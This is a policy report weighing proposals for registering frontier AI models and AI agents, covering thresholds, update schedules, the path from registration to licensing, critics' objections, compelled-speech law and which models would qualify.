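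A version would need a full submission if it beat the previous leader by 20 per cent on an evaluation of a dangerous ability, or if it passed a set score. McKernon and colleagues give the example of scoring 80 per cent on a test of whether a model can replicate itself, though they admit that no reliable test of that kind existed. The percentage rule would also stop working near the top of the scale. Once a version has scored above about 83 per cent, even a near-perfect later version could not beat it by 20 per cent.

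#### Two years or three

The design includes time limits because developers keep getting more from the same compute. At the pace McKernon and colleagues cite, methods improve enough in a little over two months to match the effect of using 20 per cent more compute. Without a time limit, a developer could add much more capable models to an old family and report only their names.

McKernon and colleagues recommend a complete submission for a version released some time after the initial registration, "e.g. after 3 years". They also say that a model must go into a new family, which always starts with a complete submission, if its developer deploys it more than two years after the initial registration. If both periods begin when the developer first registers the family, the two-year limit applies first and the three-year limit never has any effect. McKernon and colleagues do not suggest different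 starting dates, so a legislature could drop the three-year limit.

#### Why not put everything in one family?

A developer would save work by putting all its models into one family for as long as the time limit allowed. McKernon and colleagues try to discourage this by requiring every model in a family to have the same security measures and degree of openness. A company that publishes the weights of its small models but not its large ones would need at least two families. If a later law imposed stricter duties on one model, those duties would also apply to the rest of its family.

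The threat of stricter duties would have little effect at first, because the registry would not impose any. A company that kept all its models closed and protected them equally well could put a coding assistant and a biology model in the same family. It would have to make a full submission if the biology model set a new high on one of the four measures. Otherwise, officials might learn little more about that model than its name.

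### Twice-yearly updates and older registries

Twice a year, the developer must correct each entry or confirm that it is still accurate, even if it has released nothing new. For example, a company might have weakened the security around an old model or opened it to new users, and neither change would be reported under the family rule.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, proposed that companies report every quarter and include their plans for the following six months. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers and add little useful safety information. They also rejected yearly updates, because the field moves so fast that entries would be out of date by the end of the year. Their alternative covers only what a company has already done, so officials would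 lose the early warning of large training runs that the BIS plan offered.

A company that sells in several countries might have to do all this in each one. McKernon and colleagues want governments to align their forms so that registering in many countries takes little more work than registering in one, and they suggest that countries could accept each other's registrations. For that to work, the margins, data categories and family rules would have to match.

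Of the older registries the 2024 proposal cites, the one for American medicines is the closest match, though new medicines also go through a separate approval process and a registered AI model would not. Drug makers update their listings every June and December, and a listing does not mean that the FDA has approved the drug or verified the information, according to the FDA's *Electronic Drug Registration and Listing System (eDRLS)*. Food facilities renew their registration only every other year, but they must accept inspections, and the FDA can suspend a facility whose food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, according to the agency's *Registration of Food Facilities and Other Submissions*. The European chemical registry requires far more work. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must collect or generate safety data, and the agency checks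 that the file is complete before it issues a number, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017). Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens effectively need a licence, because they must hold a certificate that "denotes approval", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, and get permission before making many kinds of change.

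## Registration as groundwork for later rules and licences

McKernon and colleagues left licences, compulsory tests and safety standards out of their proposed registry. Filing would give officials more information, but it would not make any model safer unless they acted on it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues start from the later rules and ask what information those rules would require.

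Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why rules for particular uses of AI would not be enough. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has a model. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

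Regulators would therefore have to deal with developers directly. They would need safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Registration is one source of that information. The paper's abstract mentions registration and reporting requirements, but its chapter on the subject covers voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, and does not design a register.

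Anderljung and colleagues proposed initial standards under which developers would test for dangerous abilities, check how reliably the model does what people intend, and bring in outside experts. The results would decide how widely a developer could release the model. Governments could begin by encouraging voluntary certification, though Anderljung and colleagues expected this to be too weak for frontier models. A supervisory authority could publicly name developers who broke the rules, fine them or shut them out of the market. Licensing would go further because it could stop a release before it happened. They would also consider requiring a licence to develop a model, since thieves can steal it before release and its developer can use it internally.

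They thought governments could start on standards and information in 2023, but wanted licences only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other measures looked inadequate. Early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and might favour established companies. An agency with too few experts might also end up serving the industry it regulated.

A footnote in the paper gives an example of how a registry can become an enforcement tool. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares. The company continues to exist but loses a benefit that the law ties to registration. A model registry would give officials similar power only if the law made a benefit, such as the right to sell the model, depend on registration.

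### What developers would report, and to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail what developers might report. It describes a system, which need not include a registry, in which developers report to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. Hadfield was again a co-author, and two others worked at Google DeepMind, so this too is partly the same group's view.

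Only government would learn where a developer expects people to use its models and how it builds them, including the architecture, data and computing power planned for future training runs. All three groups would receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents, including near misses.

This is much more than the 2024 registry would collect. In cybersecurity, for example, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers list their training datasets and the locations of their data centres. Five months later, McKernon and colleagues left out these two items, although Hadfield contributed to both papers.

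Commercial information is also hard to separate from safety information. A new method for making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a trade secret. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but do not offer a precise rule for separating the two.

To encourage developers to share safety information with competitors, Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute such information should receive it from others. This incentive is weakest for the developer that already knows the most, whose reports would be the most useful to others. In a voluntary system, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. Reports to competitors could leave out the developer's name, although readers might guess it from the tests described.

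If reporting were compulsory, reciprocity would matter less, and governments could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. But a duty to disclose test results may lead developers to test less, because a bad result could help someone sue them. The 2024 registry has the same problem, since it asks for the results of whatever tests the developer has run. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability arising from taking part. A legislature would need to draft this narrowly, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a dangerous model just by reporting the danger.

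### From a filing to a rule

Suppose officials fear that new models can find and exploit software flaws without an expert's help, and are considering a rule in response. They could use the registry to see whom the rule would affect, consult every registered developer before writing it, and notify them when it took effect.

Registry filings could help officials decide where to set the threshold for later rules or licences. Imagine ten registered models, five trained with more than 3 × 10^26 operations and five with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26. All five of the larger models can carry out dangerous attacks, and so can one of the smaller ones. A threshold of 3 × 10^26 would miss one dangerous model. Lowering it to 10^26 would catch all six but burden four harmless models. Given these results, officials might decide to regulate by tested ability instead. Without the filings, they would have to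 guess how many dangerous models each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would burden.

This works only if developers have run comparable tests, which the 2024 design does not require. The registry also leaves out most models below its threshold, so officials would have to test some smaller models themselves to find out whether they had the same ability.

The government needs staff who can understand the information in the registry. McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry with little outsourcing, so that its staff learn by doing the work. As warnings about outsourcing, they cite the credit-rating firms whose judgments contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They also want the people who monitor AI to stay in close contact with those who write policy, so that the rules reflect what the registry's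 staff learn.

The registry could also help officials act quickly. If one developer reported a dangerous ability in a model already on sale, officials could call that developer's emergency contact and ask other developers whether they had looked for the same ability. In a serious case, Hadfield would have officials suspend the model's registration. Business customers would then have to stop using it, and their software might check its registration status each time it sent the model a request. She leaves open whether a company should have to check the status of a model it has downloaded for internal use. The law would have to grant officials the power to give orders separately, because a list of contacts does not confer it.

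The new rule could refer to models by their registry entries. The 2024 design gives each registered model a unique identifier. A report of a cyberattack could include that identifier, so that officials could see which developer was responsible for the model, what safeguards the developer had described and whether other incidents involved the same model. Hadfield does not want all regulation to pass through the registry, though. Other agencies could write rules for their own fields and ask the registry's staff for advice.

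### The additions McKernon and colleagues had in mind

McKernon and colleagues list nine things a registry could make possible. The broadest is legislation for particular classes of model, and the table covers the other eight. They name them but don't design them, so the last column gives the likely effect of each.

| Possible addition | What it would involve | Likely effect on release |
|---|---|---|
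| Incident database | Compulsory incident reports, matched to registered models | None |
| Audits | Checks on selected companies or models | None directly |
| On-off switches | A way to shut down models above a capability threshold | None at first, but use could end later |
| Impact assessments | Evidence from the developer that the model is safe | Delay while the developer prepares it |
| Third-party evaluations | Safety tests by an outside body | Delay, or a ban if the model has to pass |
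| Responsible scaling policies | Stronger safeguards as capability or compute rises | A ban until the safeguards are ready |
| Tiered access | Limits on who may use the most powerful models | A ban for some users |
| Licences | Government approval | A ban until approval |

An incident database would mostly give officials more information. Tiered access and licences would give them the much larger power to decide who, if anyone, may use a model. McKernon and colleagues also mention pausing a model's development in extreme cases.

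### Whether registration leads to licensing

Some people object to registration because they expect it to become a permission system. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is "intended as a 'foot in the door' for excessive regulation". The list that includes licensing directly follows this denial.

Strictly speaking, the two passages are consistent. The denial is about excessive regulation, and one can want licensing to be available later without wanting it now. But the denial describes the intentions of people who would not be running the registry. A legislator who wanted licences would find much of the preparation done, with a list of models, a trained staff and a ban on using unregistered models.

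Another part of McKernon and colleagues' report is harder to reconcile with the denial. They define licensing schemes as taking effect before a product reaches the market and being able to remove it if it fails to meet the licence's requirements. Their registry also requires a filing before release and penalises businesses that use unregistered models. Later, they would make vetted safety evaluations a condition of inclusion, but they do not say whether models would have to pass them. This would still be registration if developers had only to run the evaluations and report the results, but if models had to pass, the registry would meet the report's own definition of licensing.

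China has moved from filing to approval for some AI services, and some bills in Congress have combined registration with licensing from the start. Company law moved in the opposite direction. The early trading companies that Hadfield describes needed a charter from a ruler, whereas founders today can usually just file. Congress created the American register of food facilities in 2002 and in 2011 gave the FDA power to suspend registrations, but a food factory still does not generally need the FDA's approval to open.

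A legislature could make it harder for a model registry to expand in a similar way. The law could provide that a filing takes effect on receipt and that officials may reject it only if it is incomplete. It could list the grounds for suspension, such as fraud, and make a suspension lapse after a few days unless a court extends it. It could also forbid officials to add conditions without new legislation. American courts would help to enforce these limits, because agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A licensing law might also face lawsuits, and Mark warns lawmakers in *Governing AI R&D* that legal challenges could invalidate restrictions on developing or releasing AI models.

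A later Congress could still change the law. Strict limits on suspension would also weaken the off-switch that Hadfield counts among the registry's benefits. People who fear licensing therefore have more reason to fight over the suspension power and the testing condition than over the database.

Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a related argument for what he calls "radical optionality". He thinks governments can keep more options open without significantly hindering progress, for example by encouraging better security at AI companies. Companies may disagree even if the immediate burden is small, because a developer deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run has to consider the chance that it will need a licence by the time the model is ready.

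### Registering AI agents

Hadfield's 2026 paper also proposes registering AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out by themselves. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space, set prices and hire people. The obvious person for an unpaid supplier to sue is whoever gave the instruction, but the supplier might have no way to find them.

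In mid-2025, Hadfield notes, users of agents such as OpenAI's Operator still had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase, but AI companies were working to remove that step. She wants every highly autonomous agent in the market to have a lasting public identity, recorded in an official register. If the law makes the user or developer liable for whatever the agent does, the entry would identify that person or company and give an address for legal papers. If the law treats agents as legal persons that can own property and be sued, the entry would also have to link each agent to its assets. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need agents to be legal persons, but she leaves the choice to legislatures.

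The agent register would be public so that anyone dealing with an agent could use it, whereas her model registry would be confidential because it would serve officials. Both could work as an off-switch. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, officials could quickly make an agent that broke the law worthless to its owner by revoking its registration. An agent register would probably be harder to run, because few companies can train a frontier model, but a single model can power millions of agents, some of which may exist for only minutes.

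Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the registration system that AI agents lack with the birth records and identity documents that people need to use the courts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new registered entity, the "A-corp", that would publicly tie an agent's actions to known humans. American states could adapt their existing company registries, and countries could recognise each other's A-corps as they recognise foreign companies.

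In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also propose tying each registered AI system to an identified person or company and having software check the system's legal authority as it acts. They point out that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

### Private regulators under licence

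Under Hadfield's third proposal, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, government would license several private companies to act as regulators. Government would first set the required outcome, for example that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing methods already do. The licensed companies would then work out the necessary tests and precautions. AI developers would have to hire one of these companies and stay in good standing with it, or face penalties.

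Hadfield believes that government cannot develop the tests quickly enough alone, and that competition would attract money and talent to the work. She compares the private regulators to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. But that body is a monopoly, whereas developers would choose among several regulators and would have a reason to choose the most lenient. Hadfield answers that a regulator would lose its licence and all its customers if it failed to achieve the outcomes the government set.

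That threat depends on officials being able to tell when a regulator has failed. They could count accidents involving self-driving cars, but could not wait for a biological attack to find out that a test was inadequate. Hadfield herself says there is no established science for evaluating the risks of AI systems. Hadfield and Clark (2023) also concede in *Regulatory Markets* that such a large change in regulatory methods may be infeasible, particularly in the current geopolitical climate.

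In this system, officials could use a model registry to identify which developers needed a private regulator and to decide what outcomes to ask for. The government would license the regulators, so officials would not have to approve each model. But a developer that no private regulator would accept would face penalties if it continued, so in practice developers would need a private company's permission to operate.

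## The case against mandatory registration

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed four ways of regulating AI in the United States: public disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether the necessary technical methods existed, whether government could run each scheme, and whether it would reduce the harm its supporters worried about. They do not reject registration, but they warn that a badly designed registry could leave officials knowing less than before. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the article's eleven co-authors, also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal.

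Guha and colleagues opened with the panic over synthetic biology in 2010. After Craig Venter announced a life form designed on a computer, Congress held a hearing and commentators warned of home-made bioweapons, which did not appear. Guha and colleagues suspected that fears about chatbots were similarly inflated. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots had given students without scientific training pointers on how to cause a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They thought that investigating laboratories willing to make dangerous materials might prevent more attacks than registering language models would.

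That comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it is weak evidence about later models. But supporters of a registry still have to explain how a list of models would prevent a particular harm.

### Whether officials could run a registry

A registry needs a rule for deciding which models belong in it. A rule based on dangerous abilities requires officials to measure them, but Guha and colleagues found no agreed method for measuring something like catastrophic risk. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when users fine-tune it, find better prompts or connect it to other software. Officials might decide that a model falls below the threshold, then learn months later that a new prompting technique has raised it above. Compute thresholds are easier to apply, but they track a model's abilities less closely.

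Developers may also design around the rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower chips that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to fail a qualifying test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. Guha and colleagues add that avoidance is sometimes harmless, because a developer that stays below the threshold by building a less risky model has done what the regulator wanted.

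Officials would then have to check what developers filed. Guha and colleagues point to the federal database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules, even though late reports could cost the sponsor thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone. AI filings may be harder to check than trial reports, because some claims about a model can be tested only through a detailed audit that officials may have neither the power nor the skill to carry out.

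Guha and colleagues also worry about the number of filings. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000. If only one per cent had to be registered, officials would receive 1,200 filings and could easily overlook the few that mattered.

This objection is weak against a registry of frontier models, though it is a good one against a registry of every AI system used in medicine or policing. McKernon and colleagues set their main thresholds above every model deployed before 2024, so almost nothing on Hugging Face would have qualified. The objection does apply to their much lower threshold for models in high-risk fields. Having few registrants would also make enforcement easier than it is for clinical trials, since officials could contact every frontier developer in an afternoon. But it would not help officials tell whether a developer's account of its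 own safety tests was true.

#### The benefits they concede

Guha and colleagues also give evidence in favour of registration. Earlier research by Colleen Honigsberg, a co-author, suggests that hedge funds misreported less after the law required them to register. AI developers might likewise keep better internal records if they had to file. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their safety tests in advance, as medical researchers register trials, which would make it harder to quietly drop a test after a bad result.

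Guha and colleagues' first recommendation is a system for reporting incidents. It would need less technical skill in government, and regulators could copy existing systems for aircraft and medical devices. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Guha and colleagues also acknowledge that officials need to know when two reports concern the same model, so an incident system would work better with a registry.

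The most serious challenge to Hadfield's proposal is the view that registration is most clearly worthwhile when officials can link the information to a decision. Hadfield wants officials to collect information first because they do not yet know which decisions they will face. Both positions are reasonable, but a legislature that follows Hadfield risks paying for filings that nobody uses.

### Open models and concentrated power

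Much of what the public knows about large models comes from researchers who study open ones. Registration is meant to inform government, but if it made that research slower or more expensive, it would reduce the supply of information. Guha and colleagues also fear that onerous requirements would concentrate development in large organisations. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of their article for policymakers, notes that many of the concerns about licensing also apply to registration.

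The best-known version of the argument from openness comes from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.), not to the Carnegie proposal for a registry, which appeared two days after the essay.

Howard argues that a large model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A law that demands such a guarantee forces developers to keep the model to themselves and offer the public only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others will try to steal the model or train their own, which Howard thought cost about $100 million. Most people will have no comparable model to defend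 themselves with.

Howard's main argument depends on the guarantee, which a simple registry does not require, so it applies to safety standards and licences but not to registration.

He even supports some of what a registry would do. He suggests that regulation could require developers to publish how they built and trained their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels. He also wants policymakers to build their own expertise so they don't have to defer to industry. He would most likely object that Hadfield's registry is confidential, since he wants the people using a model to have the information.

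#### Could anyone enforce it?

Howard also argues that governments cannot control who trains large models, because thousands of people could train one together over the internet on the graphics cards in their gaming computers. The organisers of such a project could also keep their model off a registry by not filing.

It would be difficult to train a frontier model in secret on volunteers' home computers, though smaller models are much easier to hide. Suppose each graphics card contributes 40 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then keep 100,000 cards busy for about 290 days, even if no time were lost sending data between homes. Officials would probably hear about an effort to recruit that many volunteers.

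The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that governments could ask data centres to report heavy users but would need more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days.

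Falcon also shows why this argument is weaker against a frontier registry. Even at the chips' top speed, 60 days of training would have taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than one per cent of the 10^26 threshold. Licensing is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, so it fails once many people can afford to build a model with that ability. A registry that follows the frontier has the more modest purpose of informing officials about the newest models before they become cheap to copy, and falling costs make that early information more useful.

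#### Market power and transparency

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected licensing to leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. A security flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products. Job applicants might get the same rejection everywhere because every employer used the same tool. The few companies in control would decide what chatbots may discuss, and could use their position to influence regulators.

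Some critics say that nobody can enforce a rule and that it will also crush competition. Both can be true if the rule is burdensome enough that honest start-ups give up rather than break it, while criminals ignore it. A licence that takes a year to get might be that burdensome, but a form that takes effect on filing probably would not be.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not oppose requiring companies to disclose information. Sixteen days later, they published a post in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, headed "Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports". They complained in the subtitle that the debate about AI's harms was taking place "in a data vacuum". Hadfield makes a similar complaint, but she wants confidential filings, while they wanted companies to publish their reports.

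Hadfield and the two Princeton scientists disagree more about what kind of technology AI is. In 2026 Hadfield wrote that transformative AI is not a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can regulate effectively. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology may see less need for a new institution but could still want the information a registry would collect.

### What registration would cost small developers

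Even a simple form burdens a small organisation more than a large one. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the compliance costs of government approval before release much more easily than start-ups can. Registration imposes the same kind of cost on a smaller scale. If a filing cost $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, that would be 0.05 per cent of a $100 million training run, but a quarter of a university group's $200,000 budget for a biology model.

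A registry limited to frontier models would mostly exempt the university group. McKernon and colleagues ask regulators to avoid overburdening start-ups if registration is later extended to them. But the lower threshold they propose for high-risk fields could cover small developers immediately.

The effect on open-weight developers is less clear. Hadfield wrote in 2026 that open-weight models did not count as frontier models because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. This is doubtful if size is measured by training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 used nearly twice that. Hadfield's original threshold, just above GPT-4, would probably have covered at least one major open-weight model.

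Registration would be easy for Meta but harder for a student who downloads one of its registered models, adjusts it slightly and posts the new version. If the law counts all the compute that went into the model, including Meta's, the student has released a frontier model and must register it. The student may have spent $100 on the adjustment and know almost nothing about how Meta trained the original.

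Lawmakers also need to choose which event triggers the duty. Howard's later work, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving someone else its weights and code, from deploying it, which can happen entirely inside the company that trained it. OpenAI deployed GPT-4o to millions of people without releasing it. A duty triggered only by release would apply to open developers but not to OpenAI. McKernon and colleagues avoid this by requiring registration before the public gets access to a model, whether through release or deployment.

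Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, raised similar concerns about open-source work. The open letter *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) warned that the bill could drive researchers out of the state, and urged legislators to regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. The bill went well beyond registration, so the warning about researchers applies much less to a registry, but the advice to regulate use would rule out a registry of base models.

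#### The question of complexity in Ottawa

A registry proposal can easily grow to include duties beyond registration, as an exchange in the Canadian House of Commons industry committee shows. According to openparliament.ca, Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, told a witness that others had recommended a federal registry of broad generative models. He said companies would have to register certain code or models, evaluate the risks and give the government a plan for reducing them. He told the witness, "If I understand correctly, you think it is too complex."

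Garon's scheme was much more demanding than the one Hadfield had put to the committee. Hadfield's registry would hold descriptions of models but no code, and it would not require any risk assessment or plan. A legislator could reasonably find Garon's version too complex and still accept Hadfield's. Supporters who don't tell legislators exactly what a company would file will end up defending a scheme they never proposed.

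### Innocent until proven guilty

In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a more general argument for "permissionless innovation", under which the law treats AI businesses as innocent until proven guilty and leaves people mostly free to create new things. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published a month later, he argues that uniform rules imposed from above are unlikely to work. He prefers professional codes, audits and impact assessments that industry and other organisations develop and revise by trial and error.

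Some of Thierer's arguments apply only to licensing. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that he warned governments would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people training frontier models without permission, and that he doubted China would follow the same rules. A registry doesn't require permission to train anything, so officials would not need to stop anyone, but they would still need a way to find developers that had failed to file.

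His objection to uniform mandates does apply to registration. The R Street Institute article *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. It contrasts this with the broad compliance duties in recent state laws. A compulsory registry would impose such a duty, since every qualifying developer would have to file whether or not its model had done any harm.

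The R Street Institute has also been wary of milder transparency rules. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* describes an "onslaught" of regulation and lists transparency mandates and nutrition labels among the proposals. Howard recommends nutrition labels, so not all opponents of licensing oppose compulsory disclosure.

Supporters of a registry can reply that registration does not imply guilt, just as it does not when drivers register their cars or founders register their companies. Thierer could answer that motor vehicle registration came after people had seen what cars could do, and that speculative harms do not justify making AI developers report to the government.

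The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar argument in economic terms. It told regulators that government should act only to correct a demonstrated market failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. It also stressed the value of waiting for better information. For a model registry, this reasoning becomes circular because the companies hold much of the evidence that might demonstrate a failure. Waiting is more useful if somebody is collecting that evidence in the meantime, and companies may not volunteer the parts that would justify regulating them.

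#### Regulating use alone

Howard says that developing a model cannot in itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He thinks the law should regulate risky uses, such as medicine, and access to dangerous laboratories and equipment. He would require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Hadfield answers this with the example of electricity, another general-purpose technology. Governments regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that run on it, so that appliance makers can rely on a stable and safe supply. But engineers know what makes an electricity supply safe, whereas Hadfield herself says that nobody has an equivalent science for AI. The comparison therefore supports paying attention to the underlying model more than it supports any particular rule.

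A registry also interferes less with development than Howard feared, because the 2024 design requires registration only when a developer gives the public access to a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier regulation should target large developers as companies rather than models or uses. They therefore object to a list of models but not to special duties on the firms that build them.

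### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Mandatory registration would require developers to make statements in their filings, so they could challenge the requirement as compelled speech.

Courts judge some compulsory statements more leniently than others. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far that rule extends beyond advertising. Where it does not apply, the government may have to show that it has a compelling reason for the requirement and has kept it as narrow as possible.

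In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give those reports to the state's attorney general on request. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

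In the NetChoice case, the state had promised to keep the reports confidential. Hadfield's registry would also be confidential, but the decision suggests that confidentiality would not be enough to defeat a constitutional challenge.

But the content of the filing would matter. The number of operations used in training is a measurable fact, whereas a developer that has to explain how dangerous its model might be is giving an opinion, which is closer to what the court objected to in 2024. Test results fall somewhere in between, because a score of 70 per cent on a biology test is a fact, but experts may disagree about what it means.

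In a more recent case, however, a federal judge declined to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued the state at the end of 2025, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. The March 2026 decision was an early ruling by a single trial judge, and it applied only while the case continued. But the law covers facts about how a company built its model, which are also the core of a registry filing.

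In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered measures much stronger than registration, including model licensing. They concluded that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. Scher is not neutral, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Their conclusion also doesn't settle whether mandatory registration is constitutional, because licensing restricts what a developer may release, while a registry requires the developer to disclose information, and courts analyse the two separately. A short factual filing would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a compulsory essay on the model's dangers might not.

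### Objections to the design and objections to the duty

A legislature could meet many of these objections, at least partly, by changing the design.

| Objection | Possible change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The entry rule does not match the risk | Review the threshold every year and name the tests that count | Some capable small models would stay out until the next review |
| There would be too many filings | Register only frontier models at first | Officials would learn little about specialised models |
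| Small and open developers would suffer | Count only the compute a person adds to an existing model, and exempt academic research | Large open-weight developers would still have to file |
| Nobody would check the filings | Pay for independent audits and make developers register tests in advance | Auditors would need access and could become too close to the companies |
| The law would compel opinions | Ask for measurements and test results | Courts might still apply a strict standard |

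The fear that registration will turn into licensing is harder to remove through careful drafting of the law. The Hoover Institution notes that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and expressly said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. By August the administration had reportedly finalised the details, and the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that the framework was "voluntary" in name only.

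None of the changes in the table would satisfy Thierer, or anyone else who believes the law should regulate only uses of AI. They would object even to a one-page form, because they don't think a developer should have to tell the government about a model that has harmed nobody. Hadfield thinks the government's lack of knowledge about these models is itself a good reason to require registration. More evidence about how well registries work would not fully settle this disagreement, which is partly about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

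A time limit might make a registry easier for some opponents to accept. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that AI regulations expire unless legislators renew them. If a registry law expired after five years, supporters seeking to renew it would have to tell legislators which decisions the filings had improved.

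## Which models or companies would have to register

The 2023 and 2024 proposals both set their thresholds just above the best models at the time, so that only the next generation would have to register. Developers have since built that generation, so readers can now check which models the thresholds would have covered.

### How many models would have qualified

Hadfield and colleagues wanted a threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4. The simplest numerical version is GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, about half of GPT-4's total. It estimated that 14 of them, including one that Meta was still training, were above GPT-4's compute and 11 were at or below it.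 It gave no figure for the other eight, which include OpenAI's o1 and o3. A threshold set at GPT-4's compute in 2023 would therefore have covered between 14 and 22 models two years later, few enough for a small office to handle.

These counts are rough because developers often published too little to calculate a model's compute directly. In many cases Epoch estimated it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

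Far fewer models had reached the 2024 threshold of 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also have reached it, though Epoch calls its estimate speculative. Grok 4 probably did too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, whereas Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

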